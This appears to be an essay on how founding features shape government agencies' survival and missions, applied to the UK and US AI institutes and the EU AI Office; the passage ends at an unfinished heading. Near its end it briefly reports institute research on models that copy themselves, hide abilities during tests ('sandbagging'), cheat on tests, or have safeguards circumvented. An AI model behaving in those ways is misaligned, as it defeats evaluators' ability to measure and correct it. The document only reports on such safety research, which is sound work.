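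Lewis adds that Congress has less reason to close an insulated agency. The views of the middle member of Congress change slowly, while the president's can shift sharply every four or eight years. An agency that the president can't steer should therefore stay closer to what Congress wants. This is plausible, but Lewis assumed it rather than measured it, because nobody has a common scale for the policies of hundreds of agencies.

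As a senator in the late 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the country's waterways so that transport policy would not change with each administration. But as president, he complained that transport policy had become fragmented and supported a single department that would answer to the White House.

### How many agencies actually close?

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* was the first attempt to count how many government agencies survive. Kaufman listed the agencies in American cabinet departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Only about 15% had disappeared.

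This method misses every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration, for example, ran from 1933 to 1935, so it could not appear in Kaufman's data. The same survivorship problem here makes agencies look much more likely to survive than they were.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided it by starting from each agency's creation. It studied 426 federal agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, according to the *United States Government Manual*. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The article gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%. The 2004 article counts 250 endings among 423 agencies and correctly gives 59%.

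Later writers have sometimes misdescribed the 59% figure. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, wrote that fewer than 40% of the 426 organisations that existed in 1946 were still there in 1997. But Lewis's agencies were created throughout that period, so one founded in 1990 had only seven years in which to fail before the data stopped. The chance that an agency dies within fifty years should therefore be higher than 59%.

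Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An agency that only got a new name, or moved whole into a larger agency, didn't count as ended. When an agency ended, someone else usually took over its work. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and created the Surface Transportation Board to carry on its remaining duties. So the 59% is a share of organisations, and the share of government activities that stopped must be far smaller.

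### Which founding features go with a long life?

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as agencies created by executive action. The yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the founding president. It was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House, presumably because a threatened agency then had fewer allies who could block its closure.

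The 2004 article looked at particular kinds of insulation. Lewis used a statistical model to estimate the chance of surviving fifty years, with an agency's other features held at their average values:

| Feature | Agencies with it | Agencies without it |
|---|---|---|
| No ordinary White House budget review | About 60% | About 20% |
| Regulatory work | 48% | 25% |
| Fixed terms for the head or board | 35% | 25% |

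Being created by statute raised a body's chance of surviving fifty years by 20 to 30 percentage points. Rules that reserved some seats for the other party more than doubled that chance. Being run by a board or commission lowered it, unless the members also had fixed terms and the seats were split between parties.

Fixed terms are useful for testing Lewis's theory because they don't make an agency legally harder to close. If agencies with fixed terms still last longer, that supports his idea that Congress is happier with them. But this is one of the weakest results in the article. The estimate is only a little larger than its margin of error, and it is significant only at the most lenient level Lewis used.

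The fifty-year figures also need some caution. The data cover 52 years, so only agencies created in the first year or two could have been observed for fifty years, and the rest of the estimate is projection.

A bigger problem is that politicians choose which agencies to insulate. They may favour agencies with powerful supporters, who would later protect the agency whatever its legal form. Lewis controlled for the type of work and for the political situation at the founding, but had no measure of how much outside support each agency had. Some of the apparent effect of a statute is probably due to the support that helped the agency get one.

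An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Using Lewis's data, Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk starts fairly low, peaks at around five years, and then falls. People had assumed that it was highest just after an agency's creation and fell every year. Carpenter and Lewis explain the pattern by learning. Closing an agency is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, so politicians wait until they know whether the agency is any good. This takes a few years because they hear about it only occasionally, usually when something has gone wrong. The risk later falls because an agency that has avoided disaster for twenty years has a record that outweighs one bad episode.

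The age at which agencies are most at risk of being abolished is less certain, because in one version of the analysis the risk was about as high in the second year as in the fifth. Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies created by a department's own order had about two-thirds the risk of those created by presidential order, and agencies created by statute had about a third.

### The New Deal bodies

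Boin and colleagues tested the same ideas on 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. All of them began under the same president, party and economic crisis, which removed many differences in founding conditions that might confuse the comparison.

Sixteen of the 63 bodies still existed in 2007. Nineteen of the 63 lasted five years or less and 20 lasted at least fifty, and very few lasted close to the average of about 28 years. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83% of the closures happened, so opponents of the New Deal were not the main cause.

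At first sight, the way a body was created made an enormous difference. The eight bodies created by executive or departmental order lived for 8.5 years on average, and the other 55 for 31.3 years. (Bodies still alive in 2007 count only up to that year, so the true gap is, if anything, wider.)

But the route of creation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took other features into account. One likely reason is that the sample includes eight relief organisations, which gave people work or money during the Depression and lasted 8.1 years on average. These probably overlap with the bodies created by executive order. Roosevelt used an executive order to create the Works Progress Administration, the largest relief agency. It closed once the war had ended mass unemployment, and might have done so even if a statute had created it.

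The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out an effect, because with eight bodies the study could easily have missed one of the size that Lewis found. In the fullest model, bodies clearly created by order had roughly twice the risk of bodies that were not clearly created by either order or law, but the uncertainty runs from a slightly lower risk to nearly five times the risk. The estimate for creation by law is a slightly higher risk, and it is just as uncertain.

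The result for independence is stranger. A body counted as independent if it wasn't part of a larger department or agency. The researchers let the effect of independence change with age, and estimated that an independent body's risk of closure, divided by that of an otherwise similar body inside a department, was

hazard ratio = exp(1.987 − 1.171 ln *t*)

where *t* is the body's age in years and ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 1 means that the two risks are equal. At year 2, ln *t* is 0.693, so the exponent is 1.987 − 0.812 = 1.175, and the ratio is about 3.2. The two terms cancel when ln *t* = 1.987/1.171, or about five and a half years. After that, independence protects. The pattern for bodies run by a board or commission is similar:

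| Age | Independent, compared with inside a department | Board or commission, compared with a single head |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| 5.5 years | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 20 years | 0.22 | 0.12 |

One possible reason that distance from the president endangers a body at two years old but protects it at twenty is that a young body mainly needs a patron. Roosevelt stayed in office until 1945, so for the first decade the president was the New Deal's strongest supporter, and a body inside a department had a cabinet secretary to argue for it. Later presidents had less reason to care about these bodies, and distance from the president became an advantage.

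Another possibility is that independence had no effect on how long bodies survived. Suppose that half of the independent bodies were flimsy temporary boards, and the other half were solid institutions with important work to do. If the flimsy ones all closed within five years, only the solid ones would be left from the sixth year on, and independent bodies as a group would then look very safe from closure. The New Deal list contains both kinds. The Textile Labor Relations Board lasted three years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission still exists. The researchers controlled for some differences between bodies, but they had no direct measure of how solid each one was.

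Boin and colleagues' evidence about what causes closure comes mainly from 47 closures, and their fullest model uses these to estimate twenty separate effects, which is fewer than three closures per effect. They argue that they have plenty of data because observing 63 bodies every year gives 1,854 observations, but that number is misleading because most of those observations are years in which nothing happened. The results also change with small decisions about coding. Measured on a five-point scale, distance from the president was harmful at first and helpful after about 4.4 years. When the researchers sorted the same bodies into broader groups, the pattern reversed, and insulation from the president appeared to help at first and harm after about 14 years.

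The New Deal study is decent evidence that the effect of a founding feature can change over an agency's life. The specific turning points are much less reliable, and the figure of five and a half years is a poor basis for planning an agency.

### British agencies

It should be hard to protect a British agency by design, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost anything. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, therefore expected new governments to close many of their opponents' agencies. They studied 723 British arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) between 1985 and 2008, and 420 of them ended.

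Contrary to expectation, a large gap between the political views of the founding government and the current one made essentially no difference to the risk of closure (hazard ratio 1.001). The body's purpose mattered much more. Regulators had about half the risk of bodies representing groups such as consumers. Bodies with their own executive functions, and government departments without a minister, had a little over half the risk of purely advisory bodies.

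Greasley and Hanretty explain the regulators' survival by the government's reputation with investors. A company that builds a water treatment plant wants to know that the rules will be similar in twenty years. If ministers abolish the water regulator, investors will doubt the government's other promises too. This gives ministers a reason to keep the regulator even when the law doesn't protect it.

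The lack of a party effect is harder to explain. Each party may leave the other's agencies alone, hoping for the same treatment later, or the agencies may adjust to a new government well enough that nobody bothers to close them. If agencies adjust, their long survival is poor evidence that founding features persist, because they would have survived by giving up some of those features.

### How securely are the AI bodies founded?

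None of the three government AI bodies has a statute of its own, but they don't all have the same protection.

| Body | Legal basis | What it would take to close it | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Ministers' decision; part of a department | A decision by ministers | £66 million a year |
| US institute | Commerce Department's decision; part of NIST | A decision by the Commerce Secretary or the president | $10 million a year |
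| EU AI Office | European Commission decision of January 2024; the AI Act also gives it tasks | A Commission decision for the office itself; a change in the law to end its tasks | Part of the Commission's budget |

The EU AI Office is in the strongest position. The Commission could reorganise it, but somebody would still have to supervise the companies that make general-purpose AI models, because the AI Act requires it. Only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting on a Commission proposal, can change that requirement. The American evidence suggests that functions outlive organisations, and in this case the law protects the function more strongly than the office.

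The US institute has the weakest position and by far the least money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The small budget limits what the institute can do, but it may not help much to predict how long the institute will last. Lewis's studies had no closer measure of size than whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, and this made no clear difference to survival.

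Politicians in both countries have tried to make the institutes more secure. In November 2024 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body. Parliament had not passed such a law by early December 2026. If it passes one, the institute will become a type of body that was terminated at a rather high rate between 1985 and 2008. It also couldn't count on the extra protection that regulators seem to have, because it does research and doesn't regulate anyone.

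In the United States, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills in 2024 to establish the institute in law, but neither passed before that Congress ended. In early June 2026, a bipartisan House proposal included writing existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the institute in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

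A statute would prevent a Commerce Secretary from closing the institute alone. It wouldn't guarantee funding, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another. It also wouldn't necessarily make the institute independent. That would require a provision such as a fixed term for the director, and the evidence that fixed terms prolong an agency's life is fairly weak.

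On Lewis's figures, the US institute was likely to survive this long, despite unfavourable conditions. It has no statute, the presidency changed party fourteen months after its founding, and Republicans then held both the White House and Congress. The last two conditions together roughly triple the risk of an agency ending. But Lewis counted 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years, so the ordinary risk is a little under 4% a year. Even at three times that rate, an agency has nearly an 80% chance of surviving two years.

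The US institute's survival since January 2025 is very weak evidence of how secure it is. It turned three in November 2026, and if Carpenter and Lewis are right, agencies are in the most danger at around that age. Small research units may not follow the same pattern, however. Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government manual, so the institute might not have qualified for the sample.

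### Moving the US institute's staff closer to the White House

The institute's loose legal basis mattered in 2026. According to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised on 12 October, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the institute. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration now planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

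On 8 November ABC News reported a slightly different account from two former government officials, who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is easy to start and reverse, and it leaves few documents for outsiders to check. It isn't clear from these accounts how much of the October plan has gone ahead.

Critics see a loss of independence because the people who make the administration's AI policy would also manage those who test AI models, and might not welcome a result that makes the policy look bad. The critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry.

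Others expect the institute to gain influence, and perhaps more money. A finding that a model can help with cyberattacks is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. The institute already has a role in the administration's plans for testing frontier models before release, and its staff may help the people running those plans more by working alongside them than by sending memos from another department.

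Both could happen at once. Staff might be heard when the White House wants their findings but have trouble being heard when it doesn't. To tell the two readings apart, we would need to know what happens to an unwelcome result, such as a test that suggests an important American company should delay a release, but there is no public example yet.

The institute was never very independent, because it has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. Moving staff to the White House shortens the chain of command, but the president was already at the top of it. The founders could have sought a statute giving the institute real independence in 2023, though a divided Congress might well have refused. Because there was no such statute, later officials could change who the staff report to without anyone's permission. In this sense, the founding choice has had a lasting effect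 by leaving whoever is in charge free to change things.

The survival studies don't clearly show whether closeness to the president helps a body survive. In the New Deal data, closeness protected bodies for about the first four years, at least on the five-point measure. But Roosevelt's bodies kept the same president for a decade, while the US institute will have a new one in January 2029, when it is just over five years old. A body that looks like part of the previous president's staff might then be an easy target, and without a statute it would have little protection. Boin and colleagues also recorded where bodies stood in their first two years, so their results don't directly cover a body that moves later.

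### A body can survive and still change completely

Whether the UK and US institutes founded in November 2023 have survived depends on which study's definition is used. Both changed their names and stated missions in 2025. Under Lewis's rule, they survived because they stayed in the same departments. Boin and colleagues would also count them as survivors, since their study doesn't treat a new name and some new functions as the end of an organisation. But Greasley and Hanretty describe renaming as a break that wipes away an organisation's reputation, so by their definition both institutes arguably ended in 2025.

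The same disagreement affects older agencies. In 1949 the US National Archives became the National Archives and Records Service, with a new parent agency and new duties. Lewis counted this as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues counted it as the old one because it had the same head, staff and building.

If the White House took over the whole US institute, the institute would have a new name, location and functions. Lewis's rule could then count it as terminated, even though the same people might still be running the same tests on the same models. A list of surviving agencies can also hide the difference between one that lost powers and one that was left alone. Britain's Food Standards Agency, founded in 2000 after a decade of food scares, survived a new government's interest in abolishing it in 2010. It kept its name and its work on food safety, but ministers took back its responsibility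 for food labelling, where it had argued against the interests of retailers.

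## Does the founding mission last?

Governments sometimes rewrite an agency's mission, usually after a disaster or an election. If the original mission was an imprint, staff should keep working in the old way for some time after the wording changes. Two American regulators offer a partial test, because each started with aims that could conflict and later lost at least one of them. The British and American AI institutes offer another, because both governments reworded their missions in 2025.

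### Promoting aviation and policing it

Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. The founding law required the agency's head to make flying safe and to encourage the growth of civil aviation. Congress had given the second duty to the agency's predecessors in 1938.

Critics often cite a case that began in June 1972, when a DC-10 lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, and landed safely. FAA staff drafted a binding order to fix the door, but the agency's head, John Shaffer, agreed to let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, handle the repair through ordinary service bulletins to airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. A public order might have hurt sales of a new American airliner, so Shaffer's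 decision could reflect a duty to promote the industry, but it could equally reflect trust in the manufacturer.

It is similarly hard to tell whether the FAA's arguments about cost came from its duty to promote aviation. After a cargo fire in 1988, the government's crash investigators urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in a common type of airliner hold. The FAA refused because it judged the cost too high for the benefit. In May 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The investigators listed the FAA's refusal among the causes. But since 1981 presidents have required most American regulators to weigh costs against benefits, including regulators with no duty to promote an industry. The FAA would probably have done so even if safety had been its only mission, though it might have decided a close case differently.

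In October 1996 Congress removed promoting aviation from the FAA's list of priorities and put safety at the top. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not expect it to change how the agency worked. They wanted to address a public perception that its aims conflicted. They also left a separate instruction in the law to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, so the FAA still had some duty to promote aviation.

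The agency stayed close to the airlines. In 2003 it began a programme that treated them as customers. In 2007 a supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft that had missed inspections for cracks in the fuselage. Two inspectors told Congress about it the following year, and the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed the agency's overly collaborative relationship with the airline.

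The FAA's customer programme started seven years after the law changed, so it was not just an old habit that outlived its cause, although it looks like one. The airlines had also never stopped pressing the agency to be accommodating. The FAA is therefore weak evidence that a founding mission leaves an imprint, and better evidence that deleting a phrase from the law does little while the outside pressures stay the same.

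### Oil revenue and offshore safety

The Interior Secretary created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after an inquiry found that the government was failing to collect much of the money that oil companies owed it in royalties. The new agency collected royalties, leased offshore areas to oil companies and oversaw safety on their rigs. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within weeks, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up.

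The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the demand for revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often led the agency to give safety a lower priority. Former directors told the commission that royalty matters took up most of their time. Days before the blowout, officials took less than ninety minutes to approve BP's unusual plan for sealing the well. The agency had no rule requiring the pressure test that the rig's crew later misread.

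None of this shows that an official relaxed a safety decision to raise revenue. An office with too few engineers to challenge BP might also approve a plan in ninety minutes.

Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulators at George Washington University, doubts that the conflict between revenue and safety caused the disaster. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, summarise his reasons. One associate director ran revenue collection, another ran offshore operations, and only a small number of senior officials dealt with both. Before the spill, would-be reformers had worried that the two groups worked together too little, because they thought the separation made the agency bad at collecting money. The popular explanation took hold only afterwards, when splitting the agency was the obvious remedy to propose. (American nuclear regulation had gone through a similar split in the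 1970s.)

Carrigan thinks that mixed missions can do harm. He compared American agencies using White House ratings of federal programmes, and found that regulators that also did other kinds of work were worse, on average, at achieving their goals than either agencies that mainly regulate or agencies that hardly regulate at all. In staff surveys, their employees were more confused about how their own jobs served the agency's goals. On this account, a second mission harms performance by confusing staff, even if nobody trades safety for money.

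The dissent is a good argument against the idea that revenue collectors pressured safety inspectors, but two problems remain. First, the offshore division handled both leasing and safety, so the same managers were opening new areas to drilling and policing the drilling. Salazar's reform separated those two jobs as well. Second, a few shared senior officials are enough for one mission to crowd out another if they set the budget and spend most of their week on royalties.

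The ratings also have a weakness, because politicians may give several missions to the agencies with the hardest jobs, such as managing public land, and those agencies might miss their goals even with a single mission. Still, Carrigan's average result is more useful than the story of one disaster for judging a new body. It is a reason to look for confused priorities as well as corrupt decisions.

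### The British mission, phrase by phrase

The founders of the UK institute avoided the most obvious version of the FAA's problem. The taskforce that came before it had also been looking for new uses of AI in public services and trying to build British AI capability. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that those jobs would stay in the science department, while the institute took over the safety research and testing.

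When the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute, it said the institute's mission was "to prevent surprise" from advances in AI. The founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2023), used the more modest "minimise" instead of "prevent", as did the institute's *About us* page. The table compares the policy paper with the ministerial letter of February 2025 and the institute's current web pages.

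| | November 2023 | February 2025 | Now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | "Minimise surprise" from advances in AI | Understand the most serious risks | Give a "scientific understanding" of the risks | "Surprise" dropped; the aim of understanding stayed |
| **For whom** | "The UK and humanity" | Policymakers who keep the country safe | "Governments" | "Humanity" dropped |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | Included | Named first | Cyber misuse named; weapons not listed separately | Stayed |
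| **Crime** | Cybercrime | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team | No separate heading | Widened in 2025 |
| **Bias and discrimination** | Included | Excluded | Absent | Dropped |
| **Persuasion and social effects** | Included | Not discussed | "Human influence" and "societal resilience" | Stayed in part |
| **Loss of control over AI** | Included | Risks from "the models themselves" | Alignment, control and autonomy | Stayed, in more detail |
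| **Remedies** | Basic safety research | Not discussed | "Develop and test mitigations" | Stayed, now in the mission line |
| **Powers** | "Not a regulator" | No new powers | A research organisation | Stayed |

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at a security conference in Munich in February 2025. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks and matched what the public would expect of such a body. Other parts of the department would deal with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition.

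After the name change, the institute's remit still included studying whether people could lose control of AI. The new name suggested that this work might stop, because security ordinarily means protection from people who intend harm, while safety also covers accidents and systems that go wrong on their own. But the founding paper had already put "both AI safety and security" in scope, and Kyle closed his letter by warning that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks from the models themselves.

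Officials gave different accounts of how much was new. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start", as Fortune (2025) reported. But the government's announcement, reposted by a trade body in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), presented protection from security threats and crime as "founding principles" of the British approach "from today", although the institute had opened fifteen months earlier.

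Critics thought the change was real. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Other experts worried about a shift from safety to national security. Judging by the text alone, the critics were right about bias and discrimination, which the founding paper had listed alongside effects on democracy and privacy, but they had less reason to worry about loss of control.

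The institute's parent may also have changed. The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office according to its page on the government's website, but still part of the science department according to its own *About* page. If it has moved, the case for treating it as the same body founded in 2023 is somewhat weaker under Lewis's rule, which is based on changes of name, location and functions together.

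### The American mission, phrase by phrase

The US institute began with safety as its stated subject. In November 2023 the Commerce Department told it to develop standards and tests for AI models, and to help researchers study new risks and deal with known harms. Its May 2024 strategy had three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good practice, and to support other institutions working on AI safety.

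Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced this mission in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In *NIST Announcements*, a set of slides for NIST's outside advisers, Burkhardt (2025) summarised the institute's new role as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. The current NIST page has the full list of tasks.

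| | 2023–24 | June 2025 | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | "Harnessing and securing" commercial AI | The same, with "SI" for "AI" | "Safety" dropped |
| **Role towards industry** | One partner among companies, universities and civil society | "Primary point of contact" in government | The same | Added |
| **Risks** | Dangerous capabilities, other new risks and known harms | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | The same | Narrowed |
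| **Foreign AI systems** | No separate task | Compare them with American ones; look for backdoors and foreign influence | The same | Added |
| **Foreign governments** | Cooperate on AI safety | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | The same | Added |
| **Standards** | Help to develop them | Help to develop them; ensure American "dominance" abroad | The same | Stayed, with a new aim |
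| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Stayed |

The last two versions are nearly identical. Longterm Wiki's copy of the earlier page has the same clauses on foreign regulation and dominance as the present page, but uses "AI" instead of "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the president's order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the existing statute means by "artificial intelligence". So the institute's remit still covers ordinary commercial AI, although its new title suggests machines that outdo people at everything. Staff at other agencies have used both terms, sometimes on the same page.

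The June 2025 change was far more substantial. Having one point of contact could simply be convenient, since a company with a new model would otherwise have to deal separately with the energy, defence and homeland security departments. But the role also makes companies something like clients of the body that tests their products. The FAA's use of the word "customers" is an uncomfortable precedent, though the institute has less power to give up, because it can't stop a release as the FAA could ground an aircraft.

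The task of resisting foreign regulation creates a sharper conflict. Suppose the institute finds that an American model gives real help to somebody planning a biological attack. Regulators in Brussels could cite the finding to support rules that the institute is supposed to oppose. No case has come to light in which the institute softened a result for this reason. The Minerals Management Service could put revenue and safety under different associate directors, but the US institute is so small that it would find such a separation much harder. The same few experts may have to advise on both model safety and foreign regulation.

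Brad Carson, the president of ARI, welcomed the focus on security vulnerabilities and on testing both domestic and foreign models, and asked lawmakers to give the institute enough money and authority. Others objected to what the change removed. In March 2025, before the renaming, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement that dropped earlier references to AI safety and fairness and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead.

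### Did the work follow the words?

The UK institute did study bias before 2025. In early results from February 2024, its researchers reported that an image generator asked for "a poor white person" produced mostly non-white faces. But most of the testing it published in its first year covered other subjects. In May 2024 it reported on five models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act as agents, and how easily users could get round their safeguards.

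That programme carried on under the new name. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) listed work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and safeguards. Loss of control received more attention than before. The institute had built a set of tests for early signs that a model could copy itself, and had tried out ways to detect "sandbagging", when a model hides its abilities during a test. It had also published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants and agreed to work with Google DeepMind on AI's emotional and economic effects.

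Three of the four areas in the founding paper clearly continued: misuse, safeguards and loss of control. The fourth, societal impacts, also continued, but its work on bias and discrimination was deliberately dropped. The one addition was the criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. Kyle's claim that the work would not change was therefore mostly accurate.

Even some of the founding language stayed in use. The 2023 paper stated the aim of ensuring that Britain was not "caught off guard". Two years later Beaumont, who had joined from outside only a few months before, used the same words about the institute's crisis exercises. The phrase is common, but it sums up the founding mission, and by then the official mission line no longer contained it.

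This is decent evidence that the technical mission has lasted, but weaker evidence that it is an imprint of the institute's founding. The models' hacking skills and knowledge of biology grew quickly over the same period, so an institute founded in 2025 would probably have chosen many of the same subjects. Bias is a more informative case, because the institute dropped it from its mission as soon as a minister ruled it out, even though concern about biased AI had not disappeared.

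The US institute's work has changed more. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, looking at biology, cyberattacks and software development. Since its mission changed, its most visible work has been a series of reports on Chinese models. NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek's models from September 2025 and 2026, and two assessments of models from Z.ai, another Chinese company.

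The institute's first DeepSeek report compared the company's models with American ones on performance, cost and security. It also measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese government. So the institute tests foreign models for one kind of political slant, while its parent agency has stopped asking partners to work on fairness.

It kept its older interests. In January 2025, under its original name, it had begun testing whether attackers could hijack AI agents, and it continued both its work on agents and its joint work with the British. The new administration's *AI Action Plan* gave it other tasks. According to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), one of these is to help government and industry prepare for failures of AI systems.

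The list of reports may exaggerate the shift. Anyone can download the Chinese models, test them and publish the results, but the institute can test an American model before its release only if the developer agrees. It may be doing as much private testing of American models as it did in 2024, or more. We can say that its public work moved towards the new mission, but not how its staff divide their time.

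The word "demonstrable" has had less visible effect than it might have. The institute has published on models that cheat in tests, which is close to the British work on sandbagging. The word could have ruled out research on how models behave without human direction, because the most serious dangers there have not yet happened. But a failure that testers can reproduce in a laboratory presumably counts as demonstrable, whatever its larger implications.

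The timing of the two changes makes it harder to tell what caused them. Britain's government changed in July 2024, but the institute kept its name and mission for another seven months. Kyle announced the new name a few weeks after President Trump took office and days after an AI summit in Paris. The American change came in June. Fortune noted that Kyle's message resembled the American administration's warnings against being too cautious about AI. Each government may have had its own reasons, but a shift in the international mood would explain both changes about as well.

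### What a mission statement binds

The wording of a mission has practical effects when people use it to write contracts or budgets. In 2026 the US institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the *AI Action Plan*, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Britain, a researcher who wanted to test models for racial bias would now have to explain why the institute should pay for something that a minister has told Parliament it will not focus on.

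A government can give the same work to another agency without changing an institute's mission. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on frontier models directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The order was consistent with the US institute's mission, which gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, but it assigned classified work on one of the institute's main subjects to other agencies.

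Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House that month to defend the institute's role, after reports that it had been told to stop publishing its findings. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the institute and the NSA work together (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd was appealing to the institute's mission, but he could not enforce it. A commerce secretary had written the mission, and the same administration could reinterpret it.

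Broad missions also leave staff to set priorities, and staff often choose what they can measure. Carrigan and Poole describe how America's workplace safety regulator spent much more of its time on accidents than on long-term illness, though its mission covered both, because accidents are easier to identify. AI testers could drift the same way without a minister telling them to. Break-ins are easy to score, while a model's effect on democracy might take years to show and be hard to separate from other causes.

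How an agency sees itself can affect its behaviour more than its formal duties do. Carrigan and Poole report Sharon Gilad's comparison of two bank regulators, one British and one Israeli, in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Both had to keep banks sound and protect customers, and both came under pressure to do more for customers. The Israeli supervisors saw themselves as guardians of sound banks and resisted. Britain's Financial Services Authority wanted to be a world leader in regulation, so it eagerly turned to protecting customers and neglected the banks' soundness.

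Leaders can change an agency's work even when its mission stays the same. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who was sympathetic to business, as chief lawyer of the agency that enforces American laws against discrimination at work. The agency began filing fewer lawsuits almost at once, although many of its staff disagreed with him. When he left, the number of lawsuits rose just as abruptly. Judging by three decades of studies of companies and agencies, the staff probably still knew how to do the old job and went back to it.

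## Do the first people hired shape those who follow?

Early staff can shape an organisation in two ways. They decide in practice what their jobs involve, because nobody has held those jobs before, and colleagues then expect the same from the next person. They also bring habits from earlier employers. A former bank examiner who joins a new AI institute will probably write reports as bank examiners do, and the people she trains may copy the format without knowing where it came from.

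An early hire's habits disappear when that person leaves unless someone else has adopted them, but the job itself can stay much the same long afterwards.

### The first person in a job

In a 2007 study of young firms, Diane Burton and Christine Beckman looked at the person who created each post, such as head of marketing, and at how quickly that person's successors left. Some of these first holders had the usual background for the job, but others did not, such as an engineer running marketing.

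| | Later holder has the usual background | Later holder has an unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| **First holder had the usual background** | Lowest turnover | Higher turnover |
| **First holder had an unusual background** | High turnover | High turnover, but lower if the background matches the first holder's |

Suppose the engineer spent her time writing technical notes for customers and never bought an advertisement. Her successor comes from an advertising agency. Sales staff keep asking him for technical notes, which he writes badly, and nobody has set aside money for the campaigns he does well. Another engineer would fit better, although outsiders would still find the choice odd.

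Burton and Beckman found that the firm's own history mattered more than the wider business world's settled views on what a marketing head should be like. Many organisation theorists would have expected the man from the agency to do well anywhere because he fit those views.

Firms that give jobs to people with unusual backgrounds may be disorganised, and disorganised firms lose staff. That could explain the high turnover in the bottom row, but it doesn't explain why successors who resembled the first holder stayed longer. The study also looks at who leaves, and a post could have high turnover without any change in the work.

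Founders also influence who gets hired later. Beckman and Burton, in *Founding the Future*, followed top management teams from a firm's founding to its stock-market listing. The founders' experience predicted the backgrounds of later managers, and teams with narrow experience had trouble broadening it. One plausible reason is that people find it hard to judge candidates in a field they don't know. If so, an institute that starts with only machine-learning researchers might struggle to hire a good biologist, even if it can afford one.

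### What people bring with them

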